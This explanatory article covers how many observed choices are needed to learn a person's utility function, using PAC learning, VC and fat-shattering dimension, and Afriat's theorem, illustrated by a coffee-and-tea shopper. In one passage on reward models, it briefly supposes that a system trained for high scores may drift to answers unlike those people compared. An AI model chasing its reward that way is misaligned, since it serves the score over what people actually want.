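# Sample complexity of learning human utility functions from observed choices

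## What observed choices reveal and what a sample bound promises

The sample complexity of learning a utility function from choices is the number of choices an observer must see to reliably predict a person's further choices. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so economists infer them from what people buy. Computer scientists later asked how many purchases this inference requires, and for which kinds of utility function no number of purchases is enough.

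*Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2018) illustrates the problem with a market researcher who watches a consumer shop every day as prices change and wants to predict what the consumer will buy next. The smallest interesting version has one shopper and two goods.

### One shopper, two goods

A shopper has $12 to spend on loose coffee and tea, each sold at that day's price per ounce. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, such as four ounces of coffee and no tea. She can afford any bundle that costs $12 or less, and she buys the affordable bundle to which her utility function gives the highest number. Unless bundles tie for the highest number, her utility function, the prices and her budget determine what she buys. Economists call the rule that gives her purchase at each set of prices and each budget the demand function. An observer sees a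 few values of the demand function and never sees the utility function.

Revealed preference is the inference that a chooser prefers the option she took to the others that were available. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define it precisely for shopping. A purchased bundle is revealed preferred to every bundle that cost no more at that day's prices, and strictly revealed preferred to every bundle that cost less. If coffee and tea both cost $2 an ounce and a shopper spends her $12 on six ounces of coffee, she reveals that she finds the coffee at least as good as six ounces of tea, or three ounces of each. Her purchase gives no direct information about bundles she could not afford.

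Such inferences can contradict each other. Suppose coffee later falls to $1 an ounce while tea stays at $2, and she now spends $12 on six ounces of tea. Six ounces of coffee would have cost her only $6. The earlier purchase implies that she likes the coffee bundle at least as much as the tea bundle, the later one implies that she strictly prefers the tea bundle, and no utility function that rises with quantity is consistent with both. Economists say that a utility function rationalises a set of past choices when it fits them exactly. The condition that utility rises with quantity is needed because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant function, which makes the shopper indifferent between all bundles, rationalises any data.

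### Fitting three purchases and missing the fourth

Assume now that the shopper's utility is linear: an ounce of coffee is always worth *a* ounces of tea to her, so the utility of a bundle is *a* × coffee + tea. She then puts the whole budget into whichever good gives more utility per dollar. That is coffee when the price of coffee divided by the price of tea is below *a*, and tea when the ratio is above *a*. (Zadimoghaddam and Roth cap the supply of each good at one unit, so that a shopper who has bought all of the better-value good moves on to the next. The price ratio decides the order in the same way.)

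An observer records three days and wants to predict a fourth. Two candidate utility functions, with *a* = 1.8 and *a* = 2.6, give these results:

| Day | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Actual purchase | Prediction with *a* = 1.8 | Prediction with *a* = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $2 | 6 oz coffee | 6 oz coffee | 6 oz coffee |
| 2 | $6 | $2 | 6 oz tea | 6 oz tea | 6 oz tea |
| 3 | $3 | $2 | 4 oz coffee | 4 oz coffee | 4 oz coffee |
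| 4 | $4 | $2 | not yet seen | 6 oz tea | 3 oz coffee |

The first three days show only that *a* lies between 1.5 and 3. The values *a* = 1.8 and *a* = 2.6 both fit those choices perfectly, so the record doesn't favour either one. They predict different choices on day 4, when the price ratio is 2. Six ounces of tea are worth 6, while three ounces of coffee are worth 5.4 if *a* = 1.8 and 7.8 if *a* = 2.6, so the first value predicts tea and the second predicts coffee.

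This is a mild case, because a linear utility over two goods has only one unknown parameter. Functions from a richer set can differ far more between the observations. Tests of whether a consumer is rational have the same problem, because a perfect fit is informative only if there are enough data for a wrong model to have failed. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022) consider a consumer who makes ten grocery trips, each at different prices, and satisfies every revealed preference condition. They warn against concluding much from this, since many irrational buying patterns would also satisfy the conditions over ten trips, just as a student who guesses at random can pass a ten-question exam.

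### What PAC learning promises

Researchers usually define how much data is enough using PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner commits in advance to a hypothesis class, the set of utility functions it will consider. Each case here consists of prices and a budget, drawn independently from a probability distribution the learner does not know. The learner sees a sample of cases and what the shopper bought in each, and must then predict what the shopper will buy in new cases from the same distribution.

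In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) count a learner as successful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a utility function with error at most ε. The error is the probability that, in a new case, the predicted bundle is worth less to the shopper than the one she would buy. The guarantee must hold for every distribution of cases and every utility function in the class. The sample complexity is the smallest number of observations with which some learner can achieve this. Gauthier and colleagues instead measure error as the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles, so a near miss adds little to the error.

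The error ε and the failure probability δ are easy to confuse. The failure probability δ allows for an unlucky sample, since the observer may happen to visit only on days when the prices were all alike and learn almost nothing. Even with a decent sample, a learner will still get some future cases wrong, and ε covers those errors.

The coffee drinker example shows how ε and δ determine the number of days needed. Suppose a day's prices fall in a range of ratios just below her true *a* with probability ε, and in a matching range just above it with the same probability. If the sample contains at least one day in each range, the learner can narrow *a* to a gap in which any value mispredicts at most a fraction ε of new days. One day misses a given range with probability 1 − ε, so *m* independent days all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability of missing at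 least one of the two ranges is at most twice that, so ln(2/δ)/ε days are enough to keep it to at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 74 days. Cutting the error to 1% raises the number to 369, whereas cutting the failure probability to 1% raises it only to 106, because the number of days grows in proportion to 1/ε but only logarithmically in 1/δ.

The guarantee applies only to cases from the distribution that produced the sample. Suppose that coffee in this shop never costs more than one and a half times as much as tea, so the shopper buys coffee every day and the learner correctly predicts it. If the price of coffee then doubles after a frost, the learner has no data on the price ratio at which she switches to tea. Its errors at the new prices don't contradict the theorem, which covers only the old ones. The phrase "for every distribution" in the definition means that the learner succeeds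 whatever the distribution is, provided that it stays the same. The theorem also assumes that the observations are independent. A shopper who stocks up when coffee is cheap, and then buys none for a month, violates this assumption even if the distribution of prices never changes.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

The class of linear utilities over two goods contains infinitely many functions, one for each value of *a*, yet 74 days of observations are enough. The number of functions in a class is therefore a poor guide to how much data is needed to learn it. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the shopper buys coffee, the right measure is how many different ways the functions in the class can label a set of cases.

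A class shatters a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some member of the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The coffee drinker's rule is a threshold on a line, with yes below *a* and no above it. Thresholds shatter any single price ratio, since a high *a* gives yes and a low *a* gives no. They cannot shatter a pair. For ratios 1 and 2, for example, no value of *a* gives tea at 1 and coffee at 2, because the shopper would have to want coffee only when it became more expensive. So the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. Rules that give yes inside an interval and no outside it have dimension 2, because they can label two points in any way but cannot label three successive points yes, no, yes.

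A larger VC dimension requires more data because knowing some labels on a shattered set doesn't help predict the others. If a class shatters 2*m* cases, all equally likely to be drawn, then a learner given *m* observations leaves at least half of the cases unseen. Since the class contains every possible labelling, both labels remain equally likely for each unseen case, and averaged over all labellings the learner errs on at least a quarter of new cases. If a class shatters sets of every size, this bound holds for every *m*, so the class is not PAC learnable. Conversely, any class with finite VC dimension is PAC learnable.

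The VC dimension of a class often equals its number of adjustable parameters, but counting parameters is not a reliable way to find it. The rule "yes when sin(θx) is positive" has one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension. VC dimension is defined for yes-or-no outcomes, while a purchase is a bundle of goods, so results about utility functions often use related dimensions that measure the same kind of flexibility in a class with many possible outcomes.

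### When the shopper fits the class and when she does not

So far we have assumed that some utility function in the class reproduces the shopper's choices exactly, which learning theorists call the realisable setting. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and measures the learner's error only against that of the best function in the class. If the best linear utility mispredicts 30% of a shopper's purchases, an agnostic guarantee bounds the learner's error at 30% plus ε.

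The two settings come at different prices. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives the optimal rates for a class of VC dimension *d*, up to constant factors:

- realisable: (d + log(1/δ))/ε
- agnostic: (d + log(1/δ))/ε²

Reducing the error from 5% to 1% thus multiplies the *d* term by five in the realisable setting and by twenty-five in the agnostic one. This is roughly because a shopper in the realisable setting always follows some utility function in the class, so a single contradiction rules a candidate out. A candidate that is wrong in a fraction ε of cases will usually be contradicted within a few times 1/ε observations. In the agnostic setting, any candidate may make mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. Distinguishing two rates that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, as it does to detect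 a slight bias in a coin.

Most real cases presumably lie in between, with a class that is nearly right. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled how the cost changes along the way. If the best rule in the class errs with probability *b*, then after *n* observations their learner exceeds that error by at most a constant times

√(b(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

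Solving for *n* gives a count proportional to (b + ε)/ε². For a target of ε = 0.01, a class whose best member errs 1% of the time needs about twice the realisable count, and one whose best member errs 20% of the time needs about twenty-one times as much. A slightly wrong class therefore increases the count only modestly. The theorem describes how the count grows, but its constant is 200 million, so it doesn't give a useful estimate of the number of shopping trips needed. The 74 days above came from a direct argument about one very simple class.

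Even a perfectly consistent person's choices can require the larger number of observations, because the person's rule may lie outside the class being learned. For example, a shopper might buy coffee when it is cheap and again when it is very expensive, because she takes a high price as a sign of quality. Her rule is fixed and free of noise, but it is not a threshold. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study this situation, in which a fixed rule outside the class produces all the labels. They cite a 2014 result by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner showing that if there is no limit to the number of cases on which two members of a class can disagree, the worst case still takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. Thresholds are such a class, since two of them disagree on every price ratio between them. To rely on the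 smaller number of observations, an observer needs grounds for believing that the class contains the person's rule, and the person's consistency alone is not enough.

### Where the question came from

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 with almost the opposite aim to learning utility from choices. Isaac, in lecture notes on the theory, quotes Samuelson's hope of freeing the study of consumers "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". Later economists mostly used choices to infer utility. The central result on fitting a utility function to choices comes from Afriat (1964), *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which was published in a journal in 1967. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*, credit Afriat with the first necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility function to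 rationalise a finite set of purchases.

For decades, researchers mostly studied whether past purchases were rationalisable. According to Zadimoghaddam and Roth, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra were the first to pose the problem in learning-theory terms, in 2006. They assumed a distribution over observations, made prediction the explicit goal, and found that some restriction on the utility functions is necessary.

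Designers of AI systems now face the same problem as market researchers. They cannot write down what people want from a chatbot's answers, for example, so they ask people to choose between answers and use those choices to train a reward model, which scores the system's outputs. Each choice takes someone's time, so the number needed matters in practice. The limit to cases from the same distribution also matters here, because a system trained to earn high scores may begin to produce answers unlike any that people compared.

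## Deciding whether to learn the next choice, the ranking or the utility function

After three days of purchases, the observer knew that the coffee drinker valued an ounce of coffee at between 1.5 and 3 ounces of tea. Whether that is enough depends on how the observer will use it. A shopkeeper ordering stock needs to predict what she will buy. A friend shopping for her only needs a bundle she will like nearly as much as her own pick. Someone judging whether new prices would leave her better off needs her ranking of bundles, and someone gambling on her behalf needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

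| Target | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| The next choice | In all but a small share of new cases, the predicted bundle is worth exactly as much to her as the one she buys |
| A nearly best option | In all but a small share of new cases, the predicted bundle is worth at most ε less to her than the best one she can afford |
| The ranking | As choices accumulate, the estimate comes to agree with each of her strict preferences |
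| The utility function | The estimated utility of every option is close to the true one, on an agreed scale |

### Exact hits and near misses

A learner succeeds at predicting the next choice if it meets the PAC criterion described earlier, which Balcan and colleagues state with separate numbers ε and δ. Zadimoghaddam and Roth use a single δ for both. Only a bundle's worth to the shopper counts, so a learner is not penalized for predicting a different bundle that she likes equally well. Learning her demand function is enough to succeed, and the algorithms in both papers learn it.

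This criterion is harsh when two bundles are almost tied. Suppose the coffee drinker's true *a* is 1.99 and the learner believes it is 2.01. On day 4, with coffee at $4 and tea at $2, she buys six ounces of tea, worth 6 to her. The learner predicts three ounces of coffee, worth 5.97 to her. The prediction counts as completely wrong, although the predicted bundle is worth only half a percent less to her than the one she bought.

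Zadimoghaddam and Roth's looser criterion allows such errors. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted bundle x̂ satisfies v(x̂) ≥ v(x\*) − ε, where v is the shopper's utility function and x\* is her best affordable bundle. (Their formal definition swaps the two bundles, which would make every learner succeed, but their algorithm uses the version given here.) They also rescale utility to run from 0 to 1, because ε is meaningless without a scale. Doubling all of the coffee drinker's utilities would double the loss from 0.03 to 0.06 without changing her purchases.

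Finding a nearly best option is in one sense easier than predicting choices exactly, because any learner that does the latter also meets the looser criterion. But a purchase shows which bundle the shopper prefers without directly measuring how much less she values the others. A nearly best bundle can also look nothing like the best one, as with the coffee and the tea here. Zadimoghaddam and Roth therefore give their learner richer feedback. It proposes a bundle, and the shopper either accepts it as good enough or names pairs of goods in which one gives her clearly more value per dollar than the other.

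### What choices leave open

If a shopper chooses only among options with certain outcomes, her choices determine only the order in which her utility function ranks them. Applying any strictly increasing function to her utilities, such as the square or logarithm when they are positive, leaves the best affordable bundle unchanged. Economists call utility ordinal when only this order has meaning.

When a learner restricts the hypothesis class, any information it gains beyond the ranking comes from that restriction, not from the purchases. Purchases narrow down the coffee drinker's *a* because the learner has assumed that her utility is linear. A shopper whose utility was the square of hers would have made the same purchases, but the assumption rules that function out. Only the scale is then left to settle, and Balcan and colleagues fix it by making the weights on the goods sum to 1. They also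 define a version of the problem in which the learner picks the prices and must eventually name the utility function exactly, which is possible because they limit the number of digits in the weights.

Choices among lotteries reveal more if the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose her utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.6 for a bag of tea and 1 for a bag of coffee. She prefers the tea for certain to a coin flip between the coffee and nothing, since the flip has an expected utility of 0.5. Squaring the utilities gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which keeps the same order but would make her prefer the coin flip, so her choice rules out the squared utilities. An observer who varies the chance of winning the coffee will find her indifferent at 60%, which puts the tea's utility at 0.6 on a scale where nothing is 0 and the coffee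 is 1.

Even then, multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change any choice. The scale and the zero point are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Economists call this kind of utility cardinal.

Predicting purchases requires only the order of a person's preferences. Deciding whether a 50% chance of coffee is worth giving up a certain cup of tea requires cardinal utility. Adding utilities across people also requires a way to compare their scales, which their choices don't reveal, even when they choose among lotteries. Suppose a policy moves Ann up by 0.3 on her scale and Ben down by 0.4 on his, so the total falls by 0.1. Doubling all of Ann's utilities changes none of her choices, but the total now rises by 0.2.

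Some questions about welfare can be answered from each person's ranking alone. One is whether an allocation is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change would benefit one person without hurting another. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) work from past choices instead of known utility functions. They show that an allocation is Pareto optimal for some utilities consistent with those choices exactly when it is efficient for an incomplete ranking built from revealed preferences and an assumption of convexity.

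### When finite data recover the ranking

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) shows that an experimenter who always picks a ranking that fits the observed choices can still end up far from the true ranking, even after seeing many choices. In the paper's model, the experimenter offers a subject pairs of options and records which one she takes from each pair. The estimated rankings converge to her true ranking if, whenever she strictly prefers x to y, they eventually place x and options very close to it above y and options very close to it.

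One of their examples can be put in terms of coffee. A subject always prefers more coffee, up to a pound, and the experiment compares many different amounts but never includes zero. Suppose a candidate utility function equals 1 at no coffee, falls to 0 at some tiny amount, and then climbs steadily back to 1 at a full pound. If the dip lies below the smallest amount tested, the candidate fits every choice. If the experiment adds smaller amounts, a candidate with its dip closer to zero still fits. In the limit, the candidate ranks having no coffee as highly as having a full pound, although these are the subject's worst and best options. *Preference Identification* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, has a more general result for options that are bundles of goods with bounded quantities. For any continuous ranking the subject has, a sequence of continuous rankings can perfectly fit more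 and more of her choices and yet converge to indifference among all options.

If the experimenter knew the subject's choices over an infinite set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every possible option, continuity would determine the rest of her ranking. With finitely many observations, continuity alone rules out very little, because a continuous function can still change sharply between two of them.

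Requiring every candidate to rank more of all goods above less repairs the estimate for ordinary bundles. Suppose the subject strictly prefers x to y. By continuity, she also strictly prefers a bundle slightly smaller than x to one slightly larger than y. A rich enough experiment will eventually offer her such a pair, and she will take the first bundle. Any candidate that fits this choice and ranks larger bundles higher must then put x above y. Chambers and colleagues prove convergence under two broader conditions on the hypothesis class. First, in every ranking in the class, whenever x is at least as good as y, some option near x must be strictly better than some option near y. Second, the class must contain the limit of any convergent sequence of its members. Each coffee candidate meets the first condition, but their limit falls outside the class because it ranks zero coffee equal to half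 a pound, yet ranks no amount near zero strictly above any amount near half a pound.

Proving convergence does not establish how fast it happens. *Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) studies this for purchases, assuming that the consumer has smooth preferences, which rules out kinks in her indifference curves, and that her purchases eventually come close to every bundle in some region. If she prefers one bundle in that region to another, a finite number of purchases reveals this. But the number depends on the pair, and after any fixed number of purchases some pairs remain undecided. A PAC guarantee is stricter because it requires a number of observations, known in advance, that works for every utility function in the class.

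Their result for demand is more useful to a forecaster. For any closed and bounded range of prices within the region's reach, some finite number of purchases determines the consumer's demand to within ε at all of those prices. At any given prices, the observer can also compute which bundles the past purchases have not ruled out. Nobody can say beforehand how many purchases will be enough, but the observer can tell from the data how much uncertainty is left.

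Smoothness affects whether purchases can reveal a ranking. In 1977 the economist Andreu Mas-Colell published an example of two different rankings that lead to the same purchase at every set of prices, so no number of purchases could separate them. *Preference Identification* points out that choices between pairs of bundles can. An experimenter who can offer any pair can therefore distinguish some rankings that someone who only observes purchases cannot.

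### Correct choices from a nearly flat utility function

Even a perfect ranking does not guarantee a good estimate of the utility function. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) give an example with expected utility. They divide the true utilities by a large number *k*, then add a constant chosen so that the squares of the resulting utilities sum to 1. If the true utilities of getting nothing, tea and coffee are 0, 0.6 and 1, setting *k* = 1,000 gives about 0.5768, 0.5774 and 0.5778. These utilities predict every choice correctly, including those between lotteries. But as *k* grows, they converge to a constant, which is the utility function of someone who doesn't care what she gets.

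Fixing the length of the list leaves the origin free, so the added constant can be much larger than the differences between utilities. Fixing the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 removes this problem. For lotteries over money, Chambers and colleagues prove that with this convention the estimated utilities converge to the true ones whenever the estimated rankings do. Their result covers expected utility and many other models of choice under uncertainty. It relies on money because everyone can be presumed to prefer more of it.

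### How many noisy choices a utility function takes

The same paper also bounds the number of choices needed when people make mistakes. The options are bundles of *d* goods, and the experimenter draws random pairs from a distribution that covers the whole space. The subject chooses the option she prefers with a probability that can vary from pair to pair but always exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. The learner picks the utility function that agrees with the largest number of her choices.

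*Recovering Utility* fixes the scale by comparing each bundle with bundles that contain equal amounts of every good. If nine ounces of coffee and one of tea are as good to the subject as four ounces of each, the utility of the first bundle is 4. The error is the largest gap between estimated and true utility across all bundles.

The theorem covers two kinds of utility function. Lipschitz utilities share a limit on how fast utility can change as quantities change. Homothetic preferences stay the same when both bundles grow or shrink in the same proportion. In either case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after *n* choices is at most

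C · (K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/D),

where V is the VC dimension of the class of rankings, and C and K are constants that do not depend on the person or the sample. D equals *d* for Lipschitz utilities and 2*d* for homothetic ones. The bound is useful only if V is finite, which a Lipschitz limit alone does not ensure.

For a fixed δ, the error shrinks as (V/n)^(1/(2D)), so halving it takes 4ᴰ times as many choices. With five goods, that is 1,024 times as many for Lipschitz utilities and 1,048,576 times as many for homothetic ones. If 1,000 choices give a certain error in the Lipschitz case, the bound requires about a million to halve it and about a billion to halve it again. The true numbers may be higher for Lipschitz utilities, because the paper's proof supports only D = 2*d*, although the theorem states D = *d*.

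Predicting choices takes far fewer observations than learning the utility function. For noiseless purchases and linear utility, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the prediction error. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of error. Prediction error is the share of cases in which the learner picks the wrong option, while utility error is a gap at a single bundle, which may affect hardly any choices.

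The proof in *Recovering Utility* relates errors in predicting choices to errors in the utility function. Suppose two Lipschitz utility functions differ by Δ at some bundle x. They must disagree about a pair if one option is very close to x and the other is a bundle of nearly equal quantities whose utility falls between the two values for x. Each option must fall in a region whose width is proportional to Δ in all *d* dimensions, so a random pair meets these conditions with probability proportional to Δ²ᵈ. Up to a constant factor, a gap of 0.1 gives one such pair in 10,000 with two goods and one in ten billion with five. A learner could predict almost every choice correctly and still have a utility function that is off by 0.1 at some bundle.

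Detecting such a rare disagreement takes many observations when some choices are mistaken. The proof uses the general rate for noisy data, in which detecting a difference of ε in how often two candidates fit takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. Substituting Δᴰ for ε gives the theorem's rate of 1/Δ²ᴰ. These are upper bounds, and the proof counts only some of the pairs on which the two functions disagree, so fewer observations could be enough. The strong dependence on the number of goods is still plausible, because in a flexible class an error can be confined to a small region of the space.

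Expected utility over a few prizes has no such corners, so learning to predict random choices well also means learning the utility function. Chambers and colleagues bound the number of choices needed to recover the utilities to within η, and for three prizes and a constant error rate their bound grows as 1/η¹⁶. A direct calculation gives a much smaller number. With three prizes, the indifference curves are parallel straight lines, and a small error in the utilities tilts all of them at once, so the wrong utilities mispredict a share of random pairs roughly proportional to η. Under the general noisy rate, recovery then takes on the order of 1/η² choices, so halving the error requires four times as much data instead of 65,536 times as much.

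## Checking that the assumed kind of utility can be learned at all

Few people's tastes are as simple as the coffee drinker's linear utility, so an analyst might assume only that the shopper has some utility function and prefers more to less. Under that assumption, no number of purchases is enough to predict her next ones. An analyst should rule out this problem before working out how many observations are needed, and a short argument is often enough.

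### What it takes to fit a set of purchases

Two purchases can contradict each other, as when the shopper chose coffee over equally expensive tea and later chose tea over cheaper coffee. Longer chains of purchases can also be contradictory. For example, she might reveal that she likes bundle A at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and C strictly more than A. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out all such cycles.

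The cost of bundle x at prices p is p·x. A shopper who buys x_k at prices p_k reveals that she likes x_k at least as much as x_j whenever p_k·x_j ≤ p_k·x_k. Her purchases satisfy GARP if no chain of these inequalities leads from a bundle back to itself with at least one of them strict.

Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with quantity rationalises it. The proof also constructs such a function. It assigns two numbers to each purchase: U_k, the utility of the bundle, and λ_k > 0, the utility of an extra dollar on that day. For every pair of purchases, the numbers must satisfy

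U_j ≤ U_k + λ_k p_k·(x_j − x_k).

When GARP holds, such numbers exist, and the function

u(x) = the smallest, over all purchases k, of U_k + λ_k p_k·(x − x_k)

fits every purchase. It is piecewise linear, it rises with quantity, and it is concave, so an extra ounce never adds more utility than the ounce before it.

The coffee drinker's first three purchases are consistent with utilities of 12, 6 and 8, with an extra dollar worth 1 unit of utility on each day. If *c* and *t* are the ounces of coffee and tea, Afriat's function is the smallest of 2c + 2t, 6c + 2t − 6 and 3c + 2t − 4. On each of the three days, no affordable bundle has a higher value than the one she bought. On day 4, with coffee at $4 and tea at $2, the affordable bundle with the highest value is two-thirds of an ounce of coffee and four and two-thirds ounces of tea, whereas the two linear candidates predicted all tea or all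 coffee.

Under GARP, her first three purchases don't restrict how she can spend the $12 on day 4. On days 1 and 3, she could have afforded any bundle on the day-4 budget line but bought something else, and on day 4 she cannot afford what she bought on those days. She can afford the tea she bought on day 2, but on day 2 she could not have afforded any of the day-4 bundles that contain coffee. Therefore, no cycle can arise.

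Requiring concavity doesn't help, because any purchases that fit some increasing utility function also fit a concave one. Zadimoghaddam and Roth conclude that learning a function from the class of increasing, concave, piecewise-linear functions is "as hard (and as hopeless)" as learning one from the class of all utility functions. They also point out that the constructed functions tend to overfit, because writing one down takes as much space as listing the purchases. In the example, each purchase adds one piece to the function.

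### Parallel budget lines

Suppose that coffee and tea both cost $2 an ounce every day and only the shopper's budget changes. Her budget lines are then parallel, and whatever she buys on a day with a larger budget costs more than whatever she buys on a day with a smaller one. She can therefore reveal a preference for a richer day's bundle over a poorer day's, but never the reverse, so any purchases she makes satisfy GARP.

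Now take 100 different budgets between $12 and $12.01, and suppose that on each day she buys either only coffee or only tea. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, and by Afriat's theorem some increasing, concave utility function fits each of them. The class therefore shatters these 100 budgets, and the same argument works for any number. (Afriat's function can leave several bundles tied for best. Kübler and colleagues state a stricter axiom under which the shopper's preferences can be strictly convex, which leaves a single best bundle. All of these patterns satisfy it too.)

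A learner who has seen 50 of the 100 equally likely budgets knows nothing about purchases from the others. Averaged over all the patterns, it mispredicts at least a quarter of new purchases, as with any shattered set. The errors are also large. Six ounces of coffee and six ounces of tea are about 8.5 ounces apart when plotted as points, so any prediction for an unseen budget is off by at least 4.2 ounces on average. At least half the budgets are unseen, so the average error over all budgets is more than two ounces.

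Beigman and Vohra stated the impossibility in terms of the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for numerical predictions. A class of functions fat-shatters a set of cases at width γ if the analyst can fix a threshold for each case so that, for every way of labelling the cases high or low, some function in the class matches the labels. A function matches the labels if it is at least γ/2 above the threshold in each case labelled high and at least γ/2 below it in each case labelled low. The gap keeps trivial differences from counting. The fat-shattering dimension at width γ is the size of the largest set that the class fat-shatters.

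In the example, the analyst can set every threshold at three ounces of coffee. The shopper buys either no coffee or at least six ounces, so the class fat-shatters any number of budgets at a width of six ounces. According to Zadimoghaddam and Roth, Beigman and Vohra proved that the class of all increasing utility functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension. They concluded that no algorithm, however long it runs, can guarantee useful predictions from a finite sample for every distribution of prices and budgets.

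A class of functions with infinite fat-shattering dimension may still be learnable from perfectly consistent choices (the realisable setting). *Logical perspectives on learning statistical objects* (2025) states that a class of numerical functions is learnable in the agnostic setting if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every width, but that learnability in the realisable setting depends on the one-inclusion graph dimension. The two can differ because exact values can contain extra information. For example, if each function's values encoded a unique serial number in their distant decimal places, one noise-free observation would identify the function, however large the class's fat-shattering dimension. With the parallel budgets, buying only coffee on one day gives no clue to the choices on other days, so that class is unlearnable even without noise.

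This result is compatible with the finding of Kübler and colleagues that a finite number of purchases determines the demand of a shopper with smooth preferences to within ε, because that number depends on the shopper. One such shopper might shift from coffee to tea as her budget rises by a tenth of a cent, and another as it rises by a thousandth of a cent, so no single number of purchases is enough for every shopper.

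### Limiting how suddenly purchases can change

The 100 budgets are about a hundredth of a cent apart, so many of the patterns require a shopper who gives up all her coffee for tea when her budget rises by that amount. An analyst can exclude such shoppers by assuming that demand is income-Lipschitz, which means that at fixed prices, a one-dollar change in the budget changes the purchased bundle by at most *L* ounces. (The Lipschitz condition in the previous section limited how fast utility changes, while this one limits how fast purchases change.) If *L* is 1, a switch from six ounces of coffee to six of tea requires budgets at least $8.50 apart, so only a few such switches fit into a realistic range of budgets.

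Purchases can still jump when prices change. The coffee drinker switches from all coffee to all tea as the price ratio passes *a*. But if a shopper maximises utility over two goods, a small rise in the price of coffee can make her buy much less of it, but not much more. The rise can make her buy more only by leaving her poorer, and the income-Lipschitz condition keeps that effect small. Her coffee purchases then behave much like a threshold, which is easy to learn.

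Beigman and Vohra proved that the condition restores learnability for any number of goods. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, state the theorem for demands that share a known constant *L*. An algorithm exists that can learn any such demand from a number of observations polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

In a February 2026 version of their work, Gauthier and colleagues give an explicit bound. They assume that *L* limits how much purchases respond to prices as well as to income. This excludes the linear coffee drinker, because a tiny price change near *a* changes her whole purchase. But their proof never uses the assumption that the shopper maximises utility, so the bound also covers irrational shoppers whose purchases change gradually.

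The proof limits how many cases the class can fat-shatter. Take any two cases in a set that it fat-shatters at width γ, and label the one with the higher threshold high and the other low. Some function in the class fits these labels, so its values in the two cases differ by at least γ. Under the Lipschitz condition, the two cases must then be at least γ/L apart. With ℓ goods, each case consists of ℓ prices and one income, and a bounded region of that space has room for only about (L/γ)^(ℓ+1) points so far apart. A general theorem on fat-shattering then gives a sufficient number of purchases, up to a constant factor:

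(1/ε²) · (ln²(1/ε) · (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)).

Here ε is the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles. If prices, incomes and quantities each range over about one unit, with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula without its constant gives about 5 × 10⁷ purchases for four goods and 5 × 10¹³ for ten. At one purchase a day, four goods would take about 145,000 years. Gauthier and colleagues note that the exponent falls from ℓ + 1 to ℓ if doubling all prices and the budget leaves purchases unchanged, as it does for anyone who maximises utility. That divides both numbers by ten.

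A simple learner needs fewer purchases when the data are noise-free. It predicts that the shopper will buy what she bought at the most similar past prices and budget. For four goods, the space of prices and budgets divides into about 10⁵ cells of width ε/L. After a million purchases, at most about a tenth of new cases fall in cells with no earlier purchase, so the average error is of order ε. For ten goods, the corresponding number of purchases is 10¹².

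For Lipschitz choice functions in general, the number of observations needed must grow this steeply with the number of goods. Such a function can shift the purchase slightly up or down in each cell independently, so data from one cell help little in predicting purchases in another. Utility maximisation imposes further constraints that might reduce the number of observations needed.

The analyst also has to know *L*. Two very different purchases at similar prices and budgets can show that a proposed *L* is too small, but no finite set of purchases can show that it is large enough, because purchases could change suddenly between two observed combinations of prices and budget. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that *L* may be hard to determine in practice and describe their theorems as mainly existence results.

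### Detecting irrationality with a few dozen purchases

Gauthier and colleagues use the bound to study tests of rationality. Once there are enough purchases that every Lipschitz function fitting them is within ε of the truth, a shopper whose demand is further than ε from every rational demand will almost certainly fail the test. They also simulated a specific case to find how many purchases such tests need.

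Gauthier and colleagues simulated 500 consumers who buy four goods. Each consumer starts from Cobb–Douglas demand, which devotes a fixed share of the budget to each good, and departs from it in a way that no utility function can explain. The size of the departure, also written ε, measures how far responses to price changes violate a symmetry that utility maximisation requires. For values of ε from 0.02 to 0.25, they found the smallest number of purchases at which a test rejects its model at least 90% of the time.

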